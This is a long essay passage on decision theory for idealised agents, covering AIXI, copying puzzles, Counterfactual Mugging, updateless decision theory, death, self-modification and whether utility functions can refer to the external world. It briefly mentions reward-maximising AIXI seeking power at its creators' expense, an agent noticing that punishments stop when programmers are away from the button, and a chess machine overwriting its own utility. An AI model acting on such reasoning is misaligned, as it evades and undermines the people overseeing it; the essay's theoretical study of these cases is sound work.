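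One practical reason Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI beyond rewards is that they consider it arguable that pursuing reward would lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Their framework includes knowledge-seeking agents. It also covers a machine that cares about ducks, if its translated values are continuous, but it gives no reason to prefer that machine to one that cares about sensor readings, so the designer still has to choose the utility function.

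*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) studies agents that see only observations but have goals about the real states of the environment, such as eventually reaching a particular state. The paper extends an earlier kind of theorem to agents that cannot see the world's state directly. These theorems show that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its world. Goals about real states are therefore precise enough to support proofs about how well an agent achieves them.

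An agent in this setting may reach its goal "without realizing it". In one example, a policy moves right when it fails to observe the current state and left otherwise. Its success depends on its actual state, which its observations may not reveal. The duck machine could likewise save the flock on a night when its counter had failed. But reaching a goal by accident is not evidence that the agent aimed at it, so the definition of success does not determine whether the agent values the state it has reached.

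## Agents that are copied, forget, die or rewrite themselves

Translating values over the world into values over histories suits an agent that stands outside the world, sending it actions and receiving percepts. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, an embedded agent who is physically part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot model all of it, and other parts of it can damage, copy or reprogram her.

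AIXI resembles Alexei. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. It considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so none of those worlds contains AIXI.

Some researchers have tried to include the agent in its own model of the world. Self-reference makes this difficult, because two agents that predict each other by running each other's programs will never finish. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem. It answers questions such as whether a given machine, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above one half. A machine programmed to ask about its own output and then do the opposite doesn't prove the oracle wrong, because the oracle may answer at random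 when the probability is exactly one half, which makes the machine's output random too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a single reflective oracle can support predictors with different priors, so agents that disagree at the start can still model one another.

Wyeth and Hutter rate this approach highly, though its agents still have unlimited computing power. They also study a more direct change, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn a world that just returns each action as the next percept. But with a standard correction to its probabilities, it learns any deterministic world.

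This work concerns what an embedded agent can predict. The problem for the translation is that $h(w)$ stands for the one interaction history in a world history $w$, but a world with Emmy in it might contain two such histories, one that breaks off, or one that she no longer remembers correctly.

### One choice for two copies

Wei Dai described a case of copying in a comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Suppose you are an egoist with a perception-determined utility function, and you think you are equally likely to find yourself as either copy.

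| What is counted | The chooser takes 1 | The chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Your own expected pleasure, before copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| The chooser's own pleasure, after copying | 1 | 0 |
| Total pleasure, before or after | 1 | 2 |

Before the copying, you want the chooser to give, but once copied, the chooser takes. You would still want the chooser to give if you added up the pleasures of the two futures instead of treating them as a lottery, because the total is 2 for giving and 1 for taking. An agent that values total pleasure wants the same thing before and after the copying.

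Copying an egoist doesn't edit its utility function. Another commenter compared selfish values to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where on its disk to look for some data. The number still leads to the same data if you move the whole computer, but it leads to different data on another computer. Similarly, both copies of the egoist inherit the phrase "my pleasure", but it now refers to something different for each of them.

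An agent can agree with its later copies without being impartial between them, as long as its utility function refers to the same thing before and after the copying. Suppose the function counts only the pleasure of whichever copy wakes in the left-hand room. Both copies, including the one in the right-hand room, will then work for the copy on the left.

Copying also causes problems when converting between functions of histories and functions of worlds. A function $u$ of histories normally defines a function of worlds through $V^*(w) = u(h(w))$, but a world with two copies of the agent contains two histories, so $u$ gives it two values. We then have to choose whether to add them, average them or pick one, and each choice produces a different function of worlds. Converting from worlds to histories also fails, because the proof groups worlds by history and needs each world to belong to only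 one group. A world with two histories belongs to two groups, so the sum counts it twice.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai's post asks how anyone could program selfishness at all, and lists three designs:

- A perception-determined utility function, as in AIXI.
- A fixed world-determined function containing a description of the agent that is detailed enough to pick it out.
- A world-determined function that changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and at each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

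The last design fails Dai's copying test even though its utility function is world-determined at every moment. Before the copying, the agent cares about both future copies. Afterwards, only one copy observes that it has been chosen to make the decision, and it stops caring about the other and takes the single unit. A world-determined utility function therefore doesn't guarantee consistency if percepts keep changing it.

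The fixed function passes the test. If its description fits both copies, each copy values both, and if it fits only one, both copies value that one. Dai thinks humans cannot start out with this design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a person needs no description, because they can just point to whoever is doing the valuing. That seems a good account of ordinary selfishness, but after copying, the pointer refers to a different individual for each copy.

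Dai then asks what an agent should do when it discovers that its values have been narrowing. An artificial agent whose values change in this way would freeze its present values, since freezing is best by those values. A person might instead conclude that the narrowing was a mistake and try to return to earlier values. The person would no longer be selfish after returning to the values they had before the first observation. Dai does not say which course is right, and the formal theory does not settle the question, because each set of values is best by its own standard.

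### Omega's coin

Dai's main evidence against the perception-determined design is a different puzzle, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is a perfectly honest being that can predict what you would do. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for \$100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you \$10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear about the game when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails.

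Paying now costs \$100 and brings you nothing. Judged from before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Dai claims that perception-determined agents refuse to pay, and that they are therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that they would want to change their own way of deciding.

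It is hard to say whether AIXI itself refuses to pay, because it is unclear how anyone could explain the game to it. A commenter on Dai's post therefore proposed a simplified version of AIXI that initially gives a heads world and a tails world a probability of one half each. Once it hears "tails", it gives the tails world a probability of 1 and keeps its money.

That calculation doesn't depend on the agent valuing its own percepts. It would be the same if the woman with the pond were playing for a duck fund, with the \$100 coming out of the fund and the \$10,000 going into it.

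| What the agent values | Learns of tails, then picks the best act | Picks the best policy by its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Money it receives | refuses (0 against −100) | pays (4,950 against 0) |
| Money for the ducks | refuses (0 against −100) | pays (4,950 against 0) |

The results differ between the columns but not between the rows, so the agent refuses because it updates on the percept "tails" before choosing. Dai's claim is true of the agents he had in mind because AIXI combines updating with a utility function determined by its perceptions, but replacing that function would not make AIXI pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* reports the same pattern in the two best-known decision theories. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. Agents following either theory refuse when Omega asks, though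 they would see the value of agreeing beforehand, and neither theory restricts what the utility function is about.

The theory that pays is Dai's own. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he separated what an agent decides from and what it cares about. The agent decides from an input $X$, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It cares about how certain programs run, including the one that amounts to our universe. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version. Let $f$ be a complete plan that assigns an output to every possible input, $E$ a way for the world programs to run, and $M(f, E)$ the probability of $E$ if the agent adopts $f$. Then

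$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

The agent finds the best $f$ before it receives any input, then looks up its answer. $U$ can count either ducks or pleasant percepts in $E$, so the theory is neutral about whether utility depends on external reality or on sensory input.

Omega can still break the translation by secretly paying the \$10,000 into the duck fund on heads. The woman then sees only that the coin landed heads, whatever her policy. Given that history, the fund has gained \$10,000 if she would have paid on tails and nothing if she wouldn't, so there is no single value for $u$ to take. In the original proof, the factors for the policy cancelled because the world responded only to her actions, but Omega responds directly to her policy. Any value assigned to "heads" also contributes equally to both policies, so refusing comes out \$50 ahead. A designer could correct this by adding a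 bonus for paying on tails, but $u$ would no longer be the expected value of the fund given what she has done and seen.

A game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure but doesn't involve a supernatural being. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that it is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. When her card is low, she could lose nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. People face a similar choice when they refuse to answer a question whose honest answer is harmless, because answering it would make their silence on other occasions give them away.

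Paying Omega may not be rational. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about a third. The reply is that once Omega has appeared, a policy for responding to Omega in particular matters mostly for dealings with Omega. But the choice of policy still depends on the prior probabilities of such beings, and particular values for these are hard to defend. *Embedded Agency* adds that choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

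Philosophers also disagree about whether the inconsistency is a fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. On that view, someone who refuses Omega lacks a means of commitment but has made no mistake. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham shows that the principle has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and recommends rejecting it. This disagreement doesn't affect the dispute about sensory input, because either verdict applies equally to people who value ducks and people who value percepts.

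### What happened and what the agent remembers

An agent's interaction history includes what it has since forgotten. Suppose a patient must choose between a mild procedure, with 3 units of pain that she will remember, and a severe one, with 10 units of pain and a drug that erases the memory. If her utility function depends on the percepts she receives, the mild procedure scores −3 and the severe one −10, so she chooses the mild one. If it depends only on what she will remember tomorrow, the severe procedure scores 0 and she chooses that instead.

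Both functions depend only on experience, so someone who holds that we can value only our own inputs must still say whether that means inputs received or inputs remembered. The arguments for the reduction support different answers. If an agent could value only what it has access to, a patient who had forgotten a pain could not assign it any value. But before the pain occurs, the patient can foresee it, and most people would want to avoid it.

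The translation works for true histories but generally fails for memories. Suppose the woman remembers seeing ducks on the camera but has forgotten whether she sent money for a fence or paid to have the picture faked. The value of that memory depends on which she tends to do, so a function of memories has the same problem as a function of images. Her true history still has a definite value, but she can no longer calculate it and has to average over the histories she might have had.

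Forgetting can also leave an agent unsure what day it is. Suppose that the duck machine must treat a sick flock with exactly one dose of medicine over two days, but it loses its memory overnight and the mornings look alike. If it always gives a dose, the ducks get two, and if it never does, they get none. If it gives a dose with probability $p$ each morning, the chance of exactly one dose is

$$2p(1-p)$$

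which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it is also one half. A machine with a working memory would dose the ducks on the first morning only and succeed every time.

The two machines can have the same $V$ and the same $u$ over true histories. Forgetting removes the policy "dose on the first morning" but doesn't change the value of any outcome, and the theorem still ranks the remaining policies. Unusually, tossing a coin is better here than any fixed choice, because one rule has to govern both mornings, much as one rule governs two copies who can't tell which they are. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes Dai's approach to both situations with the line "You're all your copies at once."

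### After the last percept

Suppose the woman is dying and writing her will. She can leave her money for the fence, which gives the ducks a 0.8 chance of surviving the next year, or to a cousin, which gives them a 0.1 chance. Either way, the last thing she perceives is her lawyer nodding. A function of her percepts assigns both wills the same value. The translated function assigns 0.8 to the history in which she signs for the fence and 0.1 to the other, because the history includes her signature and $V$ depends on what follows from it.

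To cover death, the theorem has to allow histories that end at different times. If each history is marked with where it stopped, the agent again has exactly one history in every world, and the proof goes through as before. Death is therefore less of a problem for the theorem than copying, since we only have to make sure $u$ is defined for histories that stop.

It does require a prior that gives some probability to worlds that go on without the woman. An agent modelled on AIXI has trouble giving probability even to the end of its own percepts. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender, considers what such an agent would expect if it dropped an anvil on its own hardware. The agent might predict that smashing its camera would remove an obstruction and improve the view. Its hypotheses are programs that generate percepts, and after a long run of ordinary percepts, the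 simplest programs that fit will nearly always go on generating them. The critic compares the agent to a person who keeps getting burned while making toast but never seriously considers that the next attempt might end the universe.

The defender suggests punishing the agent whenever it picks up an anvil. The critic replies that the agent would then learn what its programmers think is deadly rather than what is deadly, and that it might notice that the punishments stop when the programmers are away from the button. The defender's better proposal is to add programs that halt, so that death is among the possibilities the agent considers. The critic answers that a program that halts on contact with an anvil needs extra code, which makes it initially less probable than one that keeps running.

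A halting program is also an odd model of death for someone who cares about ducks. If the program is the whole world, the pond stops existing when the woman dies. She needs a program that keeps the ducks going but sends her no more input. The two programs produce the same interaction history, so only a utility function over worlds can assign them different values, though $u$ can average over both.

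### Histories that stop

AIXI's standard hypotheses already include programs that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can determine in advance which programs will continue. Its probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might assign 0.5 to an image of ducks and 0.3 to an image of an empty pond, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure and the missing 0.2 the semimeasure loss.

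In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state in which every reward is 0 for ever. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore tries to avoid death, but the apparently trivial change of lowering every reward by 1, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, makes it seek death. For example, an agent that expects 0.6 per step for ten more steps compares a total of 6 if it survives with 0 if it dies. After the change, it compares −4 with 0.

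Lowering every reward by 1 can change whether an agent prefers a longer life to a shorter one, because it subtracts ten from the total for a life of ten steps and nothing from the total for a life that ends now. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which allows us to add the same constant to the utility of every outcome. The outcomes here are whole lives, and the amount subtracted depends on their length.

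A utility function over complete histories isn't defined for histories that stop early unless someone extends it. In a December 2025 paper on general utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing probability. If it means death, the designer assigns a utility to each stopped history, and the agent takes an ordinary expected value. If it means ignorance, the hypothesis merely fails to predict what comes next, and the missing 0.2 could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that aren't additive. In this setting, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set would give.

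An environment they call perilous shows that the readings can conflict. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one in two chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. One that always takes action 2 reaches step $t$'s reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so if stopping means death, it can expect

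$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2 \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Under the reading as ignorance, the worst continuation still contains rewards, because 1 and 2 are the only rewards there are. The agent counts on at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 whenever the interaction has lasted, which makes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 + 2^{-t}) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

So the first agent plays safe and the second gambles. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would be all zeros and the readings would agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings agree whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0, as is usual for AIXI.

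Their main positive result is that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function over finite and infinite histories. They also find that the ignorance interpretation is somewhat easier to compute with than the death interpretation. With ignorance, if a program can compute lower bounds that converge to the utility function, then a program can do the same for the worst-case value of the best policy. This can fail under the death interpretation, for instance when some rewards are negative. The advantage is theoretical, because neither program shows how close its bounds are to the true value.

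Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The pessimistic rule would also be a poor choice for the woman and her will. If the worst continuation of any history is one with no ducks, then dying with the fence paid for and dying without it both score 0, and she has no reason to sign. Their other reading serves her better, because it lets the designer give the two stopped histories the values 0.8 and 0.1. The framework can therefore represent concern about what happens after death, but the designer must base the values on a view about the world.

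### What an agent would hand on

An agent that can edit its own program chooses its successor, which may just be itself a moment later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that it scores 0.6 per step while it tries to win. After the change it would stop trying, so it would score 0 by its original standard.

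| How the machine judges the future | Leave the program alone | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| By its present function, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0 |

A machine of the first sort types the command on purpose. A machine of the second sort has no reason to type it or avoid it, so it may type it by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent judges as in the last row. Hibbard had shown that such an agent can be optimal without changing itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal policy essentially leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent therefore needs no rule against editing itself, which would also block edits that only make it faster.

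The theorem protects whatever function the agent has now, but by itself it doesn't determine whether that should be $V$ or its translation $u$. If the successor is the same agent a moment later, with the same prior and the same record, the two are interchangeable. But the woman wants the duck machine to look after the pond when she is gone. Her $u$ assigns values to sequences of letters, payments and camera images, while the machine receives counts along a cable and moves a gate, so $u$ is undefined on the machine's histories. She could translate $V$ afresh into those histories, but the new function, like $u$, would be out of date as soon as an engineer corrected the machine's model of the world. Handing on $V$ avoids this, provided that the machine's model contains something that corresponds to "ducks".

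Everitt and colleagues assume that what the environment sends the agent does not depend on how the agent has modified itself. Omega violates that assumption because it reads the agent's policy and pays accordingly. An agent that updates on its percepts would therefore gain \$4,950 on average by rewriting its decision procedure before the toss so that it pays, while keeping its utility function.

Copying gives the egoist a reason to change the function too. Before the copying, it expects 0.5 if its successors are egoists like itself, and 1 if the chooser counts the other copy's pleasure as well as its own. So by its own perception-determined standard, it does best to hand on a function of the total pleasure, which is world-determined. That function still values pleasure rather than ducks, but half of the pleasure it counts belongs to a copy whose percepts the chooser will never receive.

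## The objection that a mathematical function cannot value anything external

Passing on a concern for ducks makes sense only if a function can be about ducks, which some critics deny. One such objection appears in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). Dai was responding to Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had dismissed talk about the goals of future machines as "hopelessly vague". A reader asked whether such a machine's utility function would be about its sensory inputs, its mental models or external reality, and another answered that it would be about external reality. A third commenter, apparently the user private_messaging, objected that the idea of external reality made sense but "valuing external reality with a mathematical function" did not.

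De Blanc replies that an agent can score the ducks in a future it models. This does not answer the critic, who can say that modelled ducks are just more symbols. The critic's comments mix a claim about what functions are, a claim about where they run, and a worry about what their variables stand for.

### Numbers and ducks

The symbol argument, as we can call it, is about what a function can take as input:

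1. The domain of a mathematical function contains only mathematical objects, such as numbers and strings of symbols.
2. Ducks are not mathematical objects.
3. So no mathematical function takes ducks as input.
4. A function can value only what it takes as input.
5. So no mathematical function can value ducks.

The commenter gave no argument for the first premise, writing only that reality is "never an input domain of mathematical functions". Mathematicians don't usually restrict functions this way. A function pairs each member of one set with a member of another, and a set can contain people or ponds. Height in centimetres, for example, is a function from people to numbers. Set theorists often work with sets built from the empty set alone for convenience, but they have equally consistent theories in which sets also contain other things, called urelements. *On Goal-Models* (2026) likewise treats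 any state or trajectory of the world as a possible input to a utility function.

Some people will still feel that ducks can't literally go into a formula. It helps to write the woman's function in two parts:

$$V(w) = f(N(w))$$

$N(w)$ is the number of ducks in the world $w$, and $f$ turns that number into a utility. The function $f$ takes only numbers, but $V$ takes worlds. *Mixed Reference*, an essay on how mathematics applies to physical things, gives a similar example in which two piles of apples lie on a table and the number in one pile times the number in the other is six. This statement is about the apples, even though multiplication takes only numbers. If each pile can have from one to six apples, there are 36 possible arrangements, and the statement is true of only four of them.

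The fourth premise is wrong too, because functions don't value anything. The woman values ducks, and her utility function, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, is a theorist's summary of her preferences. The function can describe her preferences about ducks without containing any ducks, just as a railway timetable can inform passengers about trains without containing any trains.

The argument also applies to sensory experience, so it can't show that values are confined to the senses. A camera image reaches a program as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot, so a function "of sensory input" takes those numbers and not the light. Similarly, a function that describes a hedonist's preferences takes a number for the intensity of a pain, not the pain itself. If a utility function can't represent valuing ducks because ducks aren't numbers, then it can't represent valuing light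 or pain either, and nobody could value their own experiences.

The 2012 commenter could accept that, having recommended goals that lie wholly inside mathematics, such as satisfying the conditions on a set of equations. But a computer contains electric charges, not equations, and engineers have arranged some of those charges to stand for an equation's coefficients. A machine that can aim at solving an equation already works with physical tokens for something that isn't in it, so the absence of ducks from the machine can't be what stops it from aiming at ducks. However, charges in the right pattern can stand for an equation wherever the machine is, while no pattern of charges seems to be enough to make them stand for ducks. The strongest version of the objection starts from this difference.

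### Data in the machine

The data argument is about what a physical machine can calculate. Tyler (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, recommended Daniel Dewey's paper of the same name to an online discussion group, and a member called Curt Welch replied that Dewey had added nothing new. Dewey wrote of outcomes, by which he meant the overall effects of an agent's dealings with its environment. The designer gives each outcome $r$ a utility, and the agent estimates the outcome's probability from the interaction history $h$. Welch pointed out that a single function could do the work of both:

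$$Q(h) = \sum_r P(r \mid h)\, U(r)$$

This is the translation from worlds to histories. Welch took it to show that outcomes are superfluous, and he supported this with a dilemma:

1. A machine can calculate only from the sense data it has received.
2. If those data settle what the outcome was, a function of the data is enough, and there is no point in mentioning outcomes.
3. If the data don't settle it, the machine would need the powers of an oracle to know the outcome, so nobody can build it.
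4. So every machine that anybody can build has a utility function over its sense data.

The third premise does not account for estimates. A weather office has only the readings from its instruments, and from these its computer calculates a 70 per cent chance of rain in the hills tomorrow. Tomorrow's rain isn't in the readings, but the forecast is still about that rain. Keeping the rain gauge dry with an umbrella would not make the forecast less accurate. The mistake in the data argument is to confuse where a calculation happens with what it is about. Tyler made a similar point to Welch, that people conventionally assign utilities to outcomes in the universe although their senses sample only a tiny fraction of it.

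Nor are outcomes superfluous, because $Q$, like any translated function, goes out of date when someone corrects $P$.

The 2012 commenter used the data argument against Dai. Dai had said that an artificial agent could prefer one output to another because of its predicted effects on the world, even if both would lead to the same future inputs. The commenter answered that the predicted effects are a function of earlier input and internal state. That is true, but the predictions can still be about the world, just as a weather forecast computed from past data is still about the weather.

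Storing an estimate of something and storing a pointer to it can also lead to different behavior. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, one commenter argued that you can't include another person's actual utility function in your own, only your estimate of it. Another replied that you can include a pointer to it, and that the difference shows in what you would do if you found out your estimate was mistaken. Suppose you want to treat your sister to an evening at the opera because you believe she loves it. If your utility function contained your estimate of her tastes, you would still want to take her after learning that she hates opera, but if it contained a pointer to her actual tastes, you would change your plans.

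Another critic of real-world goals described a program that improves an aircraft wing inside a fluid simulator. This program resembles the person with the fixed estimate. If the simulator has the wrong figure for drag, the program has no reason to find out, whereas an engineer who wants a real wing to fly well has a reason to test it in a wind tunnel. The commenter under Dai's post noticed this difference and preferred the simulator program, because a machine whose goal exists only within a model has no reason to keep the model accurate. That may be a good reason to build the simulator program instead of a machine with a real-world goal. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that real-world goals are incoherent, because it depends on knowing what a machine with such a goal would do.

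The commenter also asked why an agent with a utility function over possible worlds would ever perform an experiment, since ruling out a world would remove its value from the total. Take two equally probable worlds. In one, foxes threaten the ducks and only a fence will save them. In the other, the threat comes from hawks and only a net will help. If the woman can afford just one of the two, the ducks survive with a probability of 0.5. If she first asks the warden to look for tracks, she can buy the right one, and the ducks survive in both worlds:

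$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$$

Both worlds stay in the sum, which was essentially Dai's answer. An agent that follows his updateless theory runs experiments so that its later actions can depend on the results.

### An agent that refuses better inputs

In another online discussion, a commenter looked for a counterexample to the view that every utility function is really a function of inputs and internal states. Suppose you offer to change a robot's sensory contents and internal state to ones with a higher utility, and threaten to reset the robot if it refuses. A robot that maximised a function of those things would accept. But a programmer can easily write a robot that answers every offer with "I would prefer not to", like the clerk in Melville's "Bartleby, the Scrivener".

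An opponent replied that the robot might not believe the offer. The commenter eventually found a better answer on the opponent's behalf. If every state has a utility of 1, nobody can offer the robot a higher one, and refusing is as good as accepting. The same discussion produced a harder case, a machine with three memory states that always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. If it were always moving to a state with a higher utility, we would need

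$$u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A)$$

which is impossible. The opponent answered with utilities that depend on where the machine is now. When it is in A, state B is worth 1 and the others nothing, and so on round the circle. This fits the behaviour, but the utilities now belong to moves between states and not to the states themselves.

The robot's refusal therefore doesn't prove that some behaviour fits no function of inputs and internal states. It does make the fit seem uninformative, since the people who proposed these functions chose them to match behaviour they already knew about, and Kosoy's construction does the same for any behaviour. A more selective refusal is more informative. Suppose that the woman accepts a second camera, although it will often bring her bad news, and refuses a service that would replace every bad picture with a good one, because she would no longer know when to mend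 the fence. A function over histories can reproduce these choices too, but to work out which values to give it, we would first have to ask how each choice affects the ducks.

### What X stands for

These replies take for granted that the woman's utility function, or a machine's, is about ducks. The reference argument questions this. Here is everything in the memory of a small decision program:

| Stored item | Number |
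|---|---|
| Utility of X | 1 |
| Utility of Y | 0 |
| Probability of X after action 1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of X after action 2 | 0.1 |

The program chooses action 1. X might stand for the survival of some ducks, but it could equally stand for a bakery staying in business, and the calculation would be the same. The argument generalises from this:

1. A function settles only which outputs go with which inputs.
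2. These pairings are the same whether its variables stand for ducks, decoys or parts of a simulation.
3. So the function doesn't settle which of these its variables stand for.
4. Nothing else settles it either.
5. So no utility function is about ducks in particular.

One sceptic applied this worry to AIXI, arguing that to make it want paperclips, someone would have to teach it what a paperclip is in every mathematically possible world or somehow single out our world. The sceptic thought neither could be done at the time.

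Renaming X "DUCKS ALIVE" would not help, because the name would be one more string of symbols, and a long description would not help either. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to reinterpret the words of a whole language so that they refer to different things while every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value even though "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If we describe ducks as feathered birds that quack, someone can reinterpret those words as well.

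The reference argument does not help a defender of the reduction, because if it succeeds, it rules out values about inputs as well as values about ducks. A variable that a programmer calls a percept might also stand for something else, since nothing in the function connects it to a camera. The 2012 commenter made a similar point about wireheading, that the wire in the head is itself outside the agent's algorithm.

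### Twin Earth

Putnam had already argued that what is in a person's head doesn't settle what their words refer to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain, instead of H₂O, a liquid with a long chemical formula that he shortened to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthman called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who is identical except for the water in his body. Both men say "water", and everything seems the same to both of them. Putnam claimed that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If a spaceship brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be mistaken.

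Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers, notably Tyler Burge, extended the argument to beliefs and other attitudes. The woman could have a double on Twin Earth who grew up beside a matching pond, where the birds look and sound like ducks but evolved separately and have a different biochemistry. The two women would have had the same experiences and would rank the same sentences in the same order. But if foxes killed every duck on Earth and Twin Earth had no such disaster, only the woman on Earth would have lost what she cared about.

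Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on others in his community who could tell the difference. The woman may likewise want teal on the pond without being able to recognise one. The warden can, so what the woman wants depends partly on what the warden and other birdwatchers mean by "teal".

This argument does not apply equally well to every desire. Oscar might say that he would be happy with XYZ, since he only wanted something to drink. In that case he and his double want the same thing, a liquid that quenches thirst. The argument works best for desires about a particular kind of thing or a particular individual, as the woman's concern for those ducks seems to be.

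### What connects a variable with ducks

If the contents of the head don't determine what a word or variable stands for, something outside the head might. In that case, the fourth premise of the reference argument is false. According to causal theories of reference, a state stands for what causes it. The duck machine stores the number 50 because 50 ducks passed the counter in the reeds, so on these theories the number stands for the ducks. *Mixed Reference* gives a similar account of the apples, in which the eyes of the person calculating the product are in causal contact with the real table.

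Putnam thought that appealing to causation could not block his reinterpretations, because the sentence "reference is a causal relation" can itself be reinterpreted. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the causal theory of reference requires the causal relation to hold, whether or not anyone has a sentence about it.

The simple causal theory has more trouble explaining mistakes. Wooden decoys can also trigger the counter, so if the number stands for whatever causes it, it stands for both ducks and decoys. A machine that filled the pond with decoys would then have got what it valued. The theory also gives no reason to say that the number stands for the ducks rather than for a later cause in the chain, such as the counter or the signal in the cable.

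Fred Dretske tried to solve such problems by distinguishing what a state indicates from what it has the function of indicating. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he proposed that a state acquires this function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. If a state came to control the gate because it indicated ducks, its function is to indicate ducks, so a decoy that triggers it produces an error.

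His essay "Misrepresentation" (1986) has an example that is harder to classify. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from the surface oxygen that is poisonous to them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. The magnet's function could be to indicate oxygen-free water, in which case it is now wrong, or to indicate magnetic north, in which case it is still right.

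Dretske thought the choice was easier for a creature that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. The woman finds out about the ducks from letters, camera images and a neighbour's phone calls, which have little in common apart from the ducks. A machine with a single counter is more like the bacteria, because it has only one way of detecting anything.

Ruth Millikan's theory, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks at how an organism uses a state instead of how the state arises. On her theory, a state stands for whatever had to be the case for the mechanisms that use it to do what natural selection preserved them for. "Biosemantics" (1989) discusses the bacteria. Their ancestors survived because they reached oxygen-free water, and magnetic north did them no good by itself, so the state that guides them stands for oxygen-free water.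 An artefact can get its functions from its designers' purposes, so if someone built the duck machine to save ducks, its numbers stand for ducks.

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of himself. A duplicate of the woman produced this way would write the same letters and sign the same cheques. But on Millikan's theory reference depends on history, and the duplicate's states would have no history of learning or selection, so it wouldn't want anything. Millikan accepts this consequence, and many philosophers count it against her theory.

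### A brain in a vat

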